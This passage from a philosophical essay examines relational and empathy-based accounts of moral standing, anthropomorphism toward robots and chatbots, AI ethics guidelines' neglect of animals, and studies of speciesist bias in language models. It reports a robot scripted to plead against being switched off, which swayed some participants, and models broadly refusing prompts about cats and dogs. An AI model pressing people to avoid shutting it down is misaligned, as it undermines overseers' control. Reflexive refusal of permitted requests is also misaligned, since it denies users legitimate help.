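| 0 | Tool use | Calculators, search engines | The ordinary duties of designers to users |
| 1 | Instrumental relation | Recommendation algorithms | Telling users that the system adapts to them, and how |
| 2 | Affective relation | Chatbots that remember users and match their emotional tone | Designers' accountability for the effects on users |
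| 3 | Deep relational bond | Companion apps such as Replika | "Graduated moral consideration" |

Pasandi and Pasandi place the case of Blake Lemoine in the second tier. Lemoine, an engineer at Google, talked to its conversational system LaMDA every day for months, and in 2022 he publicly claimed that it was sentient. Google put him on leave and later fired him for breaking its policies. They think both sides should have asked how LaMDA's design had led a trained engineer to believe it was conscious, instead of arguing about whether it was. An assessment during development could have anticipated that belief.

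That is a useful question, but it concerns what LaMDA did to Lemoine. The framework's other evidence also concerns chatbots' effects on people. Pasandi and Pasandi cite a Harvard Business School study which found that users' mental health measurably worsened after the company behind Replika changed the app's personality. They also cite a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, who were lonelier than is typical but felt that the chatbot gave them a lot of support. Three per cent said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This is good evidence that designers owe something to users. Even in the third tier, Pasandi and Pasandi justify moral consideration by the imbalance of power between a user and a system designed to make the user attached to it.

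An anthropocentrist could accept every one of these duties, since they protect humans. Pasandi and Pasandi say that the relationship is "real for the human participant", but it does not follow that there is anyone on the other side. Throwing away a toy rabbit that a child loves may be cruel, but the cruelty would be to the child.

Pasandi and Pasandi could answer that nobody can verify whether an AI system has experiences, so governments need some other basis for rules in the meantime. That is a good reason to regulate companion apps for the sake of their users. But if the same reasoning determined the moral standing of the systems, a company could raise a chatbot's standing by giving it a better memory and a more affectionate manner, even if these changes did not affect whether it could suffer.

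### Beings that nobody has met

If moral standing comes from relationships, beings that nobody relates to seem to lack it. The lizards in the remote valley have no place in any human community, and nobody has met them until the mining company arrives. It would be perverse if the company could avoid owing them anything by making sure its staff never looked at them.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can reply that people often cause the lack of a relationship and can be blamed for it. On their approach, we should ask why a farm keeps its pigs out of sight. They can add that relationships include ecological dependence and need not involve affection or even acquaintance, so the company enters into a relationship with the lizards as soon as it starts to dig.

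The first reply works for the pigs only if the farm ought to have treated them as more than raw material. We would not object to a quarry hiding its gravel from us. The difference is presumably that pigs can suffer, in which case a property of the pigs explains why they should have had a better relationship with people. The second reply protects the lizards by requiring very little for a relationship. If digging up a lizard is enough, then so is digging up a stone, and everything that people can affect has moral standing. If a relationship requires friendship or a social role, the lizards have no standing. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh need a requirement between these two, and it is difficult to see what could include the lizards but exclude the stones except a fact about lizards.

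Relationships can still affect how much we owe. A family owes its pet pig more than a wild boar, because it took the pig in and the pig now depends on it. But never having met the boar would not excuse the family for shooting it for fun. The same would apply to an AI system with no name and no users that sorted files overnight in a data centre. If it could suffer, it would need protection more than a companion app that felt nothing, even though hardly anyone would notice its suffering.

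## Does empathy help us recognise which beings matter?

If a being's moral standing depends on something about the being itself, such as whether it can suffer, people still have to recognise that feature. Many philosophers think people do this through empathy. Someone who sees a pig flinch may respond to its pain before considering any theory of moral standing. But people also empathise with things that cannot suffer, and feel very little for some animals that probably can.

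### The horse and the trailer

The psychologist Edward Titchener coined the word "empathy" in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Earlier philosophers had written about "sympathy" instead. Salzani (2025), in *Animals, Empathy, and Anthropomorphism*, finds that writers have used both words so inconsistently that anyone defining them has to stipulate a meaning. People use "empathy" for at least three different things.

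A frightened horse refuses to walk up the ramp of a trailer. Its young rider catches its fear, and her heart races and her hands sweat. Psychologists call this emotional contagion. A dealer who has loaded hundreds of horses feels no fear, but he can imagine how the trailer looks to the horse, a dark box with a hollow floor and no way out. He turns on a light inside, the horse walks in, and he drives it to the slaughterhouse. A passer-by who has caught no fear and knows nothing about horses wants the horse to be all right and offers to ring a vet.

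The rider's fear may not help the horse, since she might pull on the rope and frighten it more, or walk away to calm herself down. The dealer understands the horse best, despite caring about it least. Philosophers often make the same point with a torturer, who has to know what will hurt the victim most. Only the passer-by is concerned about the horse's welfare, but without the dealer's understanding she may not know how to help.

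### Sympathy in Hume and Smith

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that we come to share the feelings we see in others. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) he compared people to strings wound equally tight, so that the motion of one passes to the others, and he thought that sympathy operates throughout the animal world. On his account, when we see signs of fear, we form an idea of the fear, and imagination turns the idea into the feeling itself. This works best with those close to us, so Hume thought that we correct our moral judgements by taking a more general point of view. In 1751 he wrote that humanity requires us to treat gently creatures, such as animals, that are too weak to make us feel their resentment, but that justice does not apply to them.

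Hume's friend Adam Smith relied more on imagining the other's situation. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) he says that we can form an idea of another person's feelings only by asking what we would feel in his place, and that we should judge our own conduct as a fair and impartial spectator would. Smith noticed that this can give us a feeling the other person does not have. We pity a man who has lost his reason, although he laughs and sings. We even pity the dead because we imagine ourselves lying in the grave, which Smith calls an illusion of the imagination. So we can use his method to work out how we would feel in another's place, but not whether the other feels anything at all.

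Both philosophers think we would make no moral judgements without sympathy. The horse, though, was frightened before anyone sympathised with it. Sympathy may explain why we care about its fear, but the fear might still matter if nobody cared.

### Does empathy make a being matter?

The American philosopher Michael Slote gives empathy a larger part. His account, in *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010), runs roughly like this:

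1. A kind person acts out of empathic concern, which is a sort of warmth towards others.
2. When we watch her, we empathise with her in turn and feel warmed. When we watch someone cruel or indifferent, we feel a chill.
3. Moral approval consists in this warmth, and disapproval in the chill.
4. Therefore, nobody who lacked empathy could fully make moral judgements.

Slote also holds that an act is wrong if it expresses a lack of the empathic concern that a fully developed person would have. The dealer does wrong because his treatment of the horse is cold. Slote knows that people empathise more with a child drowning in front of them than with one starving far away. He thinks it is worse to ignore the drowning child, and he does not regard the difference in empathy as a bias to correct.

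Slote's view comes close to saying that empathy makes a being matter, which is a problem when people find an animal hard to empathise with. If even a warm and mature person feels little for a carp, the carp seems to have a weaker claim than a horse, however much it suffers. Slote could answer that fully developed empathy would extend to carp. He would then have to explain what makes empathy fully developed, and the obvious answer is that it responds to every being that can suffer. In that case the carp matters because it can suffer, and empathy helps a good person recognise that it matters.

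The American philosopher Lori Gruen gives empathy this more modest role. In *Entangled Empathy* (2015), she describes a process in which a person reacts immediately to another's distress, tries to imagine the other's position, and then corrects that picture by learning how animals of that kind live and what this individual is like. A rider who did this with the horse would find out how horses see in dim light and whether this one had been in an accident. Salzani reports that Gruen thinks such engagement motivates people more than sympathy, in which they view the other from outside, and that it suits relationships in which the two sides differ greatly.

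Empathy needs to be corrected by knowledge because people can feel strongly for animals and still care for them terribly. People who hoard animals may be devoted to dozens of cats and still leave them ill and underfed, a pattern that *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* examines through empathy, attachment and anthropomorphism. Gruen would tell a hoarder to attend to how the cats are doing instead of how she feels about them. But knowledge can correct a feeling only if the feeling can be right or wrong about something. Gruen asks people to attend to another's experience of well-being, so her method assumes that the other has experiences. It helps us treat a horse better once we believe the horse has experiences, but it is less useful for deciding whether a snail does.

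The Finnish philosopher Elisa Aaltola distinguishes six kinds of empathy in *Varieties of Empathy* (2018). Applied to the horse, they look something like this:

| Kind | What the person does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Projective | Imagines herself standing on the ramp | She may dislike things that don't trouble a horse |
| Simulative | Tries to imagine being the horse | Her imagination may not stretch that far |
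| Cognitive | Works out that the horse is afraid | She may know this and not care |
| Affective | Feels some of the fear herself | Her own distress may take over |
| Embodied | Responds directly to the horse's posture and movement | An unfamiliar body may be hard to read |
| Reflective | Examines her own reactions and their biases | She may reason away a sound reaction |

Aaltola values affective and embodied empathy most for opening people to animals as subjects, and reflective empathy for checking the other two. On this account, empathy again helps people notice that the horse matters. Empathy may also be necessary for being a moral agent, but that concerns the person on the ramp, not the horse's moral standing.

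### Partial and easily misled

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel makes people worse at helping. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights one small place and leaves everything else dark. A photograph of a seal caught in a fishing net may bring in many donations, though the same net holds thousands of dying fish. Bloom would rather people weighed costs and benefits and relied on a more distant compassion.

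The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes similar complaints in his own paper, "Against Empathy" (2011). He argues that empathy is partial and local, and that people can manipulate it with a good photograph. Because he believes that morality rests on emotion, he proposes replacing empathy with anger, guilt, disgust and admiration rather than with calculation. T. J. Kasperbauer has applied the idea to animals, arguing that anger at people who mistreat them is a better motive than empathy.

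Both are right that empathy is a poor guide to how much help to give, and to whom. But their alternatives do not easily answer the earlier question of which beings matter. A cost-benefit analysis of the net will include the fish only if somebody has already decided that their deaths matter. Anger at the fishing company presupposes that it has wronged someone, so the anger cannot show us who can be wronged. Anger and disgust are also hardly less partial than empathy, as our disgust at ticks shows.

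Martha Nussbaum, another American philosopher, partly agrees with the critics. She thinks compassion for animals does not require empathy, since we often feel compassion for creatures whose experience we can never share. Yet she calls empathy a prominent route to compassion, because people who never try to reconstruct an animal's experience are likely to stay obtuse about what they do to it. This seems to fit the case of the seal, whose photograph may give a donor her first reason to wonder what happens in the net. She can then ask about the fish even if she feels little for them.

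Richard Holton and Rae Langton, quoted by Salzani, raise a deeper objection. If we owe moral concern to every sentient being, we cannot restrict it to those whose perspective we can imagine, because "Sentience transcends imaginability". Nagel had already suggested this with his example of the bat. The novelist J. M. Coetzee's character Elizabeth Costello takes the opposite view, claiming against Nagel that "there are no bounds to the sympathetic imagination". In a later story, Costello has doubts after reading the historian Lorraine Daston, who argues that the idea of understanding a mind by taking up its perspective belongs to modern Western culture.

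Salzani thinks Nagel is too pessimistic and Costello too optimistic. He discusses Margaret Atwood's story "My Life as a Bat", whose narrator remembers a previous life as a bat. She describes sweetness on the tongue, warm bodies packed together in sleep, and mothers licking their newborns, all of which a human reader can recognise, and she does not mention echolocation. Salzani also treats a limit as something that makes understanding possible as well as restricting it. This is persuasive for mammals, where a reader can start from a body much like her own. A bee gives her far less to start from, and Holton and Langton's objection stands. If bees suffer, our failure to imagine it does not reduce what we owe them.

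### Imagining an injured seal

Psychologists have tested whether taking an animal's perspective makes people care more. In Schultz (2000), *Empathizing With Nature*, 180 American students looked at five pictures for thirty seconds each. Some saw people enjoying the outdoors, some saw wild animals in their surroundings, and some saw animals in trouble, such as a seal in a fishing net and an otter in an oil spill. The experimenter asked half of each group to imagine how the people or animals pictured felt, and the other half to stay neutral and objective. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they worried about environmental problems because of the consequences for themselves, other people, and plants and animals.

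Among students who saw the harmed animals, those who imagined the animals' feelings scored 5.82 on concern for plants and animals, compared with 5.01 for those who stayed objective. The gap, calculated from the published statistics, is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a medium effect by psychologists' standards. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly two experiments out of a hundred. Imagining the feelings of unharmed animals made no difference. Imagining the feelings of people in the pictures seemed if anything to lower concern for plants and animals, from 5.59 to 4.93, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

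Concern for other people also rose among students who imagined the harmed animals' feelings, from 5.19 to 6.01, so the exercise may have made them more worried about pollution in general rather than helping them see something new about seals. Sevillano, Aragonés and Schultz (2007), in *Perspective Taking, Environmental Concern, and the Moderating Role of Dispositional Empathy*, replicated the finding about harmed animals with 193 students. This is somewhat reassuring, although Schultz was involved in both experiments.

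A more serious problem is that the comparison group was also given an instruction, which was to stay objective. McCullough (2019), in *Empathy*, explains that without a third group that looks at the pictures without instructions, nobody can tell whether imagining raised concern or staying objective lowered it. In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, he and his colleagues pooled experiments on people in distress and concluded that telling people to remain objective reduces their concern, while telling them to imagine the sufferer's feelings adds little to what they would have felt anyway. If the same is true of concern for animals, Schultz's students may have already cared about the otter, and the instruction to stay objective may have reduced their concern.

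Two later experiments did include a neutral group. One asked people to take the perspective of a farmed pig, and the other asked them to take the perspective of an artificial entity. Neither exercise changed moral attitudes overall. There were signs of an indirect effect, in which people who felt more concern or closeness also had more favourable attitudes, but a few minutes of imagining a pig's perspective evidently does little to change people's views about pigs.

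In *The effect of empathy in proenvironmental attitudes and behaviors*, Berenguer (2007) led some participants to empathise with a bird or a tree. They recommended giving more money to an environmental organisation than the others did, and expressed warmer attitudes to nature as a whole. A follow-up, *The Effect of Empathy in Environmental Moral Reasoning* (Berenguer, 2010), used an invented news story about either a vulture or a young man. NAAEE, an association for environmental education, gives the sample as 126 students in Madrid, split into a control group of 26 and four groups of 25. Students who took the perspective of the vulture or the man gave more moral reasons when they discussed four environmental dilemmas. More of the reasons concerned nature for its own sake when the story was about the vulture, and people when it was about the young man.

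The result with the tree shows most clearly why such experiments cannot settle who has moral standing. A sentientist will say that participants imagined how losing a limb would feel and projected this onto something that feels nothing, while a biocentrist will say that they noticed that things can go badly for a tree. The way they allocated money is consistent with both explanations. McShane argued that people can ask whether love or awe is a fitting response to nature. They can ask the same about empathy, but they cannot answer by counting how many people feel it.

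### From chimpanzees to ticks

*Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, 2019) is the most systematic attempt to find out which species people empathise with. It used 208 photographs of 52 species, including humans, four plants and a fungus. Each of 3,509 volunteers saw 22 pairs of photographs online. For each pair, some volunteers chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they thought they could understand better, and others chose the one whose life they would save first. The researchers dropped unreliable answers and everyone who was not an adult European, which left 2,347 people.

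A species' score was the share of its pairings in which people chose it. Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91. They fell steadily the longer ago a species' ancestors had separated from ours, up to about 611 million years, and were flat beyond that. The researchers warn that the 611 million figure is imprecise. Most of the organisms without a head or a front and back are in the flat range. Scallops and sea urchins scored about as low as plants and fungi, although they are much more closely related to us. The scores for whose life to save had a correlation of 0.87 with the empathy scores.

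However, people were much less willing to save the tick than their empathy with similar animals would predict, and much more willing to save the oak. They also favoured the great white shark, so danger to humans cannot fully explain their reluctance to save the tick. Miralles and colleagues suggest that size may make people more willing to save the oak and the shark, and think that people respond mainly to visible features they share with an organism, such as a face or limbs. They point out that the scores show no sharp break between vertebrates and other animals, or between animals and plants, though laws and diets often treat these groups differently.

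That finding comes from European volunteers looking at photographs. *Just like humans*, a study of Runa villages in the Amazon, argues that empathy with animals depends on people's direct experience of them and on local ideas of how similar animals and people are, so hunters might well give different answers. The volunteers also had to choose one organism from each pair, even if they thought that neither had any feelings, as they might with an oak and a mushroom. Nobody checked whether the volunteers actually understood the animals they felt able to understand.

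Even if everyone gave the same scores, the scores would not measure moral standing. Shared ancestry can be evidence of sentience, as it is with bats, but the volunteers saw only photographs, and lacking a face does not make a scallop suffer less. The scores decline smoothly, but this is not evidence that moral standing does too, just as people's weaker interest in distant earthquakes is not evidence that the victims are less badly hurt.

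### Silent fish and pleading robots

Anyone who relied on empathy to decide which beings matter would tend to overlook animals that look and behave unlike us. Fish do not scream or change their expression when a hook goes in, and most people cannot interpret an insect's behaviour at all. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, reviews evidence that people respond to faces, eyes, voices and movements resembling their own, and adds that this bias can change. People often feel more compassion after learning about the intelligence of octopuses, the cooperation of bees or the way some fish care for their young.

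These lessons probably do some good, but they work partly by making the animals seem more like people. Looking after young is not evidence of feeling pain, and a fish that abandons its eggs may suffer just as much from a hook. Someone deciding whether to worry about fish would do better to ask how they behave after an injury and whether a painkiller changes that.

The opposite mistake is to see feelings where there are none. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to things that are not human. Salzani traces the term to the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who joked that if horses had hands they would draw their gods as horses. Scientists long treated it as a fundamental error in the study of animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal replied that it is also an error to deny traits that animals share with us, and called this "anthropodenial". Because his defence rests on common ancestry,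 it covers a chimpanzee that seems to grieve but does not extend to a robot that seems to do the same.

People still respond emotionally to such robots. In a 2013 study, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed 41 people videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. Viewers became more physiologically aroused and reported more negative feelings, including pity for the robot, when a person choked or hit Pleo than when the person stroked it. In the same year, Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner reported that people attribute more of a mind to a robot or a corpse when they read that someone has deliberately harmed it. If harm itself makes people see a victim, their feeling that Pleo is suffering cannot be good evidence that it is able to suffer.

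Feelings of this kind can affect what people do. Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had 85 people work through tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and then told them they could switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them not to. Thirteen of those people left it on, and the other thirty took longer to switch it off than the people who heard no plea, all of whom switched it off. Several of the thirteen said that they felt sorry for the robot or that it had asked them to leave it on.

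Chatbots have no bodies to hit, but they can talk about their feelings at length. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT, and about two thirds thought it might have at least some capacity for experience. The more often people used it, the more capacity for experience they attributed to it. Frequent use does not give anyone better evidence about whether a chatbot feels anything, so the trend is suspicious even if these users turn out to be right about ChatGPT.

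People do not automatically feel concern for machines. The experiment with the artificial entity did not produce such concern, perhaps because a description gives people less to respond to than a voice pleading in the same room. The researchers wrote Nao's plea and could have deleted it without changing anything else about the robot. Judging by the other group, all thirteen people would then have switched it off.

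## Which beings do AI ethics rules and AI models now consider?

Designers of robots and chatbots influence both how people respond to these systems and whose interests the systems consider. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of guidelines for these designers.

Which beings a guideline mentions can make a practical difference. Engineers have built an underwater drone called COTSbot to find coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and kill them by injection. *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok, 2025) mentions it as an example of using AI on nature's behalf. A guideline that AI should benefit people would give the engineers no reason to hesitate, and one that AI should protect ecosystems would encourage them. But a guideline against harming sentient beings would require them to ask whether a starfish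 can feel the injection.

### Counting mentions

In 2021 Andrea Owe and Seth Baum counted how often people working on AI gave moral consideration to nonhumans, meaning that they valued them for their own sake. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, they found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, or in 40 of 45 projects that aimed to build artificial general intelligence. They also found none in 38 of 44 chapters of one academic collection on AI ethics and 13 of 17 chapters of another. The only nonhumans that received dedicated attention in these two books were AI systems, although animals such as pigs are much more likely to suffer than AI systems are.

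Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropocentrism and environmental wellbeing in AI ethics standards*, used a larger sample and a looser test. They took 146 standards published between 2011 and 2021 from an earlier survey and an online inventory, leaving out those in foreign languages, and recorded whether each expressed concern for humans or nonhumans anywhere in the text. All 146 expressed concern for humans, and 26 per cent expressed some concern for nonhumans. About seven in ten listed core principles. Of these, 69 per cent had a principle about benefiting or respecting humans, and 20 per cent had one that covered nonhumans.

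Even 26 per cent is probably too high a measure of moral concern. It includes a report on driverless cars that discussed natural landscapes only because they might affect how well the cars worked. Rigley and colleagues also sorted the core principles by whether they protected nonhumans for their own sake, and some of their decisions are doubtful. They counted a principle that digital technology should conserve natural resources, although people often conserve resources to use them later. They also seem to have misread a principle from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, which recommends planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". They took this to be about conserving natural resources, but it evidently refers to money and effort.

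A third count looked only for discussion of animals. *Bringing about animal-inclusive AI*, a post on an internet forum, cites a review that found no such discussion in 77 courses on AI or computer ethics. The reviewers found some in 7 of more than 200 papers and books, and in 1 of 73 statements of principles. The exception was the Serbian government's statement, which requires AI to be compatible with the well-being of animals and mentions their capacity for pain, fear and stress. (Another forum post, *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem*, attributes these figures to Owe and Baum, but they do not match the counts in the institute's summary.)

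| Count | Documents | What the researchers looked for | Documents that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review cited in *Bringing about animal-inclusive AI* | 73 statements | Discussion of animals | 1 (1%) |
| Owe and Baum, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 84 sets of principles | Nonhumans valued for their own sake | 8 (10%) |
| Rigley and colleagues | 146 standards | Any concern for nonhumans | About 38 (26%) |

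Much of the disagreement between the counts probably comes from what the researchers looked for, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ. Nature appears in these documents more often than animals do, and it is often included for the sake of humans.

A document can leave out animals without implying that they don't matter. A guideline on hiring software, for example, has little reason to mention them. An organisation can also neglect animals in its principles and still help them in practice. Microsoft's AI ethics guidelines do not mention the importance of protecting animals, but the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute praises the company's AI for Earth programme, which supported several wildlife conservation projects. The omission is stronger evidence of disregard for animals when a document claims to cover all the important effects of AI, as many of these do.

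### Planet, living things or sentient beings

The wording of the exceptions also matters. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Coghlan, Parker and Lederman, 2026) discusses a range of prominent guidelines to argue that all general ones should cover sentient animals. It gives examples without counting them, so it shows what kinds of wording exist but not how common each kind is.

When AI ethics rules cover more than humans, they most often do so by mentioning the environment. The Australian government's principles refer to "human, societal and environmental wellbeing". The principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, refer to "people and planet". According to Coghlan and colleagues, discussion under these headings is typically about data centres' use of energy and water, or about discarded equipment. A company could reduce all of these without considering any individual animal.

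UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, includes the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems among its four core values for AI. In the supporting text, it says that humanity and other living beings need ecosystems to enjoy the benefits of advances in AI, a reason that seems ill-suited to wild animals. It mentions animal welfare only in the preamble to its full recommendation. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a large professional body, mentions animals in the introduction to a document of about 250 pages, but not in its list of principles.

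Two other documents go further. The European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) ask developers to consider risks to animals, and say that preventing harm involves considering "the natural environment and all living beings". Read literally, this is biocentrism, though the phrase was presumably not meant to include organisms such as bacteria. The Montréal Declaration, which grew out of public consultations held by a Canadian university in 2017, is closer to sentientism. Its first principle is that AI must permit the growth of the well-being of "all sentient beings", and it lets people pursue their preferences only if doing so does not harm other sentient beings.

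Most of the documents that mention nature would support the COTSbot engineers. Only the Montréal Declaration would make the starfish's feelings decisive, and it has no rule for weighing those feelings, if they exist, against the fish that depend on the coral.

### What does "human-centred" exclude?

Rigley and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the standards explicitly called for "human-centred" or "human-centric" AI, or used similar words. The European Union uses the phrase to describe its whole approach to AI. To an environmental philosopher, the phrase sounds like a declaration of anthropocentrism.

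Supporters of the phrase "human-centred" can answer that it was meant to remind companies and countries racing to develop AI that the technology should serve people in general, not only its owners, and was not a claim about animals. Stellinga and colleagues would rather put the whole biosphere at the centre, but they agree that the phrase was a response to an industry centred on technology. They call the demand noble, given that AI can entrench discrimination or put people out of work. On this reading, "human-centred" resembles "patient-centred" in medicine, which means putting patients before the hospital's convenience, without implying that nurses don't matter.

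The Commission's 2019 guidelines support this reading, because they combine a human-centric approach with concern for all living beings. If "human-centric" meant that only humans count, the guidelines would contradict themselves.

Rigley and colleagues report that human-centred standards put humans before nonhumans to a greater extent than other standards do, and conclude that a commitment to being human-centred fits the view that humans have at least greater intrinsic value. But only about forty of their standards were human-centred, and the difference has a simpler explanation. Someone who is worried about surveillance or unfair hiring will probably both choose the phrase "human-centred" and write mostly about people. Other wording does imply a ranking, such as a promise to benefit "first and foremost humans". That is closer to the Greater Value Thesis than to strict anthropocentrism, since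 putting humans first presumably means that other beings count too.

Mylius warned that a human-centred description, even an innocent one, influences what people later think to ask. A developer with a human-centred checklist, for example, may never ask how her product affects hens. Stellinga and colleagues similarly object that the phrase "human-centred" emphasises human concerns and leaves the moral status of the rest of nature unexamined.

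Battaglia, who wants ethics to remain human-centred in the sense that humans take responsibility for other beings, has three objections to the European version:

1. It rests on human rights, which belong to humans by definition. To justify putting humans at the centre by appealing to these rights is circular.
2. It treats norms as binding because a legitimate authority enacted them, which leaves open whether people would have any obligations without the law.
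3. It has no theory of value that connects humans with nature, future generations and new technologies. It merely lists them side by side, in what she calls a "superficial juxtaposition".

The first objection works against someone who cites human rights to show that only humans matter, but not against a policymaker who cites them to show that software should not discriminate against job applicants. The second objection seems to confuse what makes a rule legally binding with what makes an act wrong. A parliament's authority can explain why a ban on cruelty is legally binding, but cruelty was wrong before the ban because its victims suffered.

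The third objection is stronger. Battaglia notes that AI ethics and environmental ethics developed largely in isolation, and that the gap began to attract attention only recently, as people noticed how much energy AI uses. This would help explain why nature looks like a late addition to the list. Laws often consist of lists, and people with different theories of value can agree on a list, much as Norton hoped environmentalists would agree on policies. But a list doesn't help when two items conflict. If a data centre would speed up medical research and dry out a wetland, officials have to decide how much the wetland counts, and they may simply follow the words "human-centred" without arguing for that choice. Battaglia doesn't say how to weigh the items either.

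### From guidelines to duties

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) includes environmental protection among its objectives. According to Coghlan and colleagues, it does not mention animals, although the 2019 guidelines that preceded it expressed concern for them.

In 2025, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, gave risks to "non-human welfare" as an example of a type of systemic risk that companies should identify. Coghlan and colleagues report that this followed concerns raised about AI's risks to animals. The phrase is broad enough to cover farmed animals, wild animals and perhaps AI systems, if things can go well or badly for them. A company that follows the code should look for such risks when it assesses its model, but it could identify a risk to hens, for example, and judge it too small or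 too speculative to act on.

Coghlan and colleagues see the code as evidence that guidelines are worth arguing over, because campaigners used the 2019 guidelines to support the later wording. They also acknowledge contrary evidence. In one experiment, showing engineers and students ethical guidance just before asking them questions about technology did not change their answers. Guidelines may therefore have more effect by giving campaigners something to quote than by changing the minds of the people who build AI.

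Developers also publish principles for their own models. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem*, a 2026 post, claims that Anthropic is the only leading AI company whose core documents formally acknowledge nonhuman interests, because its principles for its Claude models mention animal welfare. The post rates Anthropic 4 out of 10 for alignment with animal welfare and gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta lower scores. An AI research tool produced most of the ratings, so they are rough, and the claim that Anthropic is the only such company could easily be wrong. The post also says that Anthropic has no animal welfare research programme and that the mention has not led to a systematic policy.

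Such a mention creates no legal duty to any animal, but it can help people hold the company to its word. Google employees cited the company's own pledges when they protested, at first successfully, against a military project. Coghlan and colleagues suggest that employees could do the same if a company promised to respect animal welfare but then began to build inhumane systems. They add that customers might sue for misleading conduct if the company had used the promise to sell its products.

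### Asking models about animals

A company's principles do not show how its models behave. In 2022, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues described speciesist bias in image recognition, language models and recommender systems. In 2024, Sankalpa Ghose and colleagues scored chatbots on how far their answers took animals' interests into account. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested later models in three ways. They first built SpeciesismBench, a collection of 1,003 remarks about using animals, such as "My new boots are made from genuine buffalo hide, they're so durable." A language model drafted the remarks and three people checked them. More than half concern meat, and most of the others concern hunting, fur or leather. They left out cats and dogs because Western societies already protect them better than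 other animals.

Seventeen models labelled each remark as speciesist or not, and as morally wrong or acceptable. On average, they labelled 86 per cent of the remarks speciesist but only 34 per cent morally wrong. They condemned 49 per cent of the remarks about fur and 28 per cent of those about meat, which matches Western custom fairly closely. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B condemned the most remarks overall, about 53 per cent.

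Newer models did not reliably condemn more of the remarks. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet labelled 30, 19 and 21 per cent of them as wrong, and the rate for Google's Gemini models fell by about six percentage points with each version.

Jotautaitė and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise speciesism but fail to judge it properly. Whether this is a failure depends on what "speciesist" means. In Hayward's usage, speciesism is arbitrary by definition, so it makes no sense to call a remark speciesist but acceptable. If the word is purely descriptive, a person who holds the Greater Value Thesis could give the same answers as the models. It is also unclear, when a model labels the remark about boots wrong, whether the label applies to the remark, the purchase or the way the buffalo lived. The score therefore measures agreement with a contested, possibly correct,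 moral view more than it measures bias.

### Boats and chimpanzees

The second method gave models questions that psychologists had already asked people, so the models' answers could be compared with human answers without assuming that one answer is right. One questionnaire used statements such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to" and a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesism. American adults had averaged about 3.6, and seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3.

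The models looked more speciesist when they had to choose whom to save. In one set of dilemmas, two boats are sinking, one carrying people and the other dogs or pigs, and there is time to rescue only one boat. The models nearly always saved a single human, even when the other boat held a hundred animals. American adults favoured humans less strongly than the models did, and children aged five to nine favoured them even less.

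A third set of questions described a human and a chimpanzee dying of a disease, with enough medicine for only one, and specified how intelligent each was. People favoured the human in every case. When the two were equally intelligent, all seven models treated them as equally deserving, and when the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five of the seven favoured it.

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models respond to mental ability instead of species, and that they save people from the boats because people are usually cleverer than pigs. That would reconcile the two results, but so would other explanations. For example, a rescued human will normally live longer than a rescued dog. The questions about medicine also emphasised intelligence, and the researchers do not know whether the models would have responded the same way to an irrelevant trait if the questions had emphasised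 that instead. It is also uncertain whether the models were reasoning about the cases, because the questionnaires were probably in their training data.

If the suggestion is right, a model could get a low speciesism score by ranking patients by intelligence, and many people would consider its readiness to do that worse than a preference for humans. When both patients were human, nearly all the models strongly favoured the more intelligent one, while people did so only weakly. Lynch and Wells were horrified that Warwick Fox's theory might require someone to weigh a wolf against a disabled person, yet a model could do well on a test of speciesism by making that kind of comparison.

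### Pigs, dogs and dinner

The third method was to have four models continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models continued in a neutral or approving way 59 per cent of the time on average, although Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to most of these prompts. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused or objected 95 per cent of the time. They justified violence in 19 per cent of the answers about farmed animals and in under 1 per cent of those about the other animals.

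This is better evidence of bias than the scores on SpeciesismBench, because it doesn't depend on a prior judgment about whether eating meat is wrong. A pig can suffer much as a dog can, so their capacity to suffer doesn't explain why a model treats them so differently. The most likely explanation is custom, since most English text treats pigs as food and dogs as companions. Developers may also have trained their models to refuse anything that sounds like cruelty to pets. The sample was small, though, and the researchers sorted the answers by hand.

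Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025) reports some improvement on a different kind of question. In October 2023, its writers asked chatbots to analyse the ethics of a sentence in which a farmer poisons his neighbour's farm animals. When the animals were chickens, pigs or fish, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually discussed the harm to the neighbour but not the harm to the animals. In November 2025, ChatGPT listed the suffering and death of the fish among the ethical issues.

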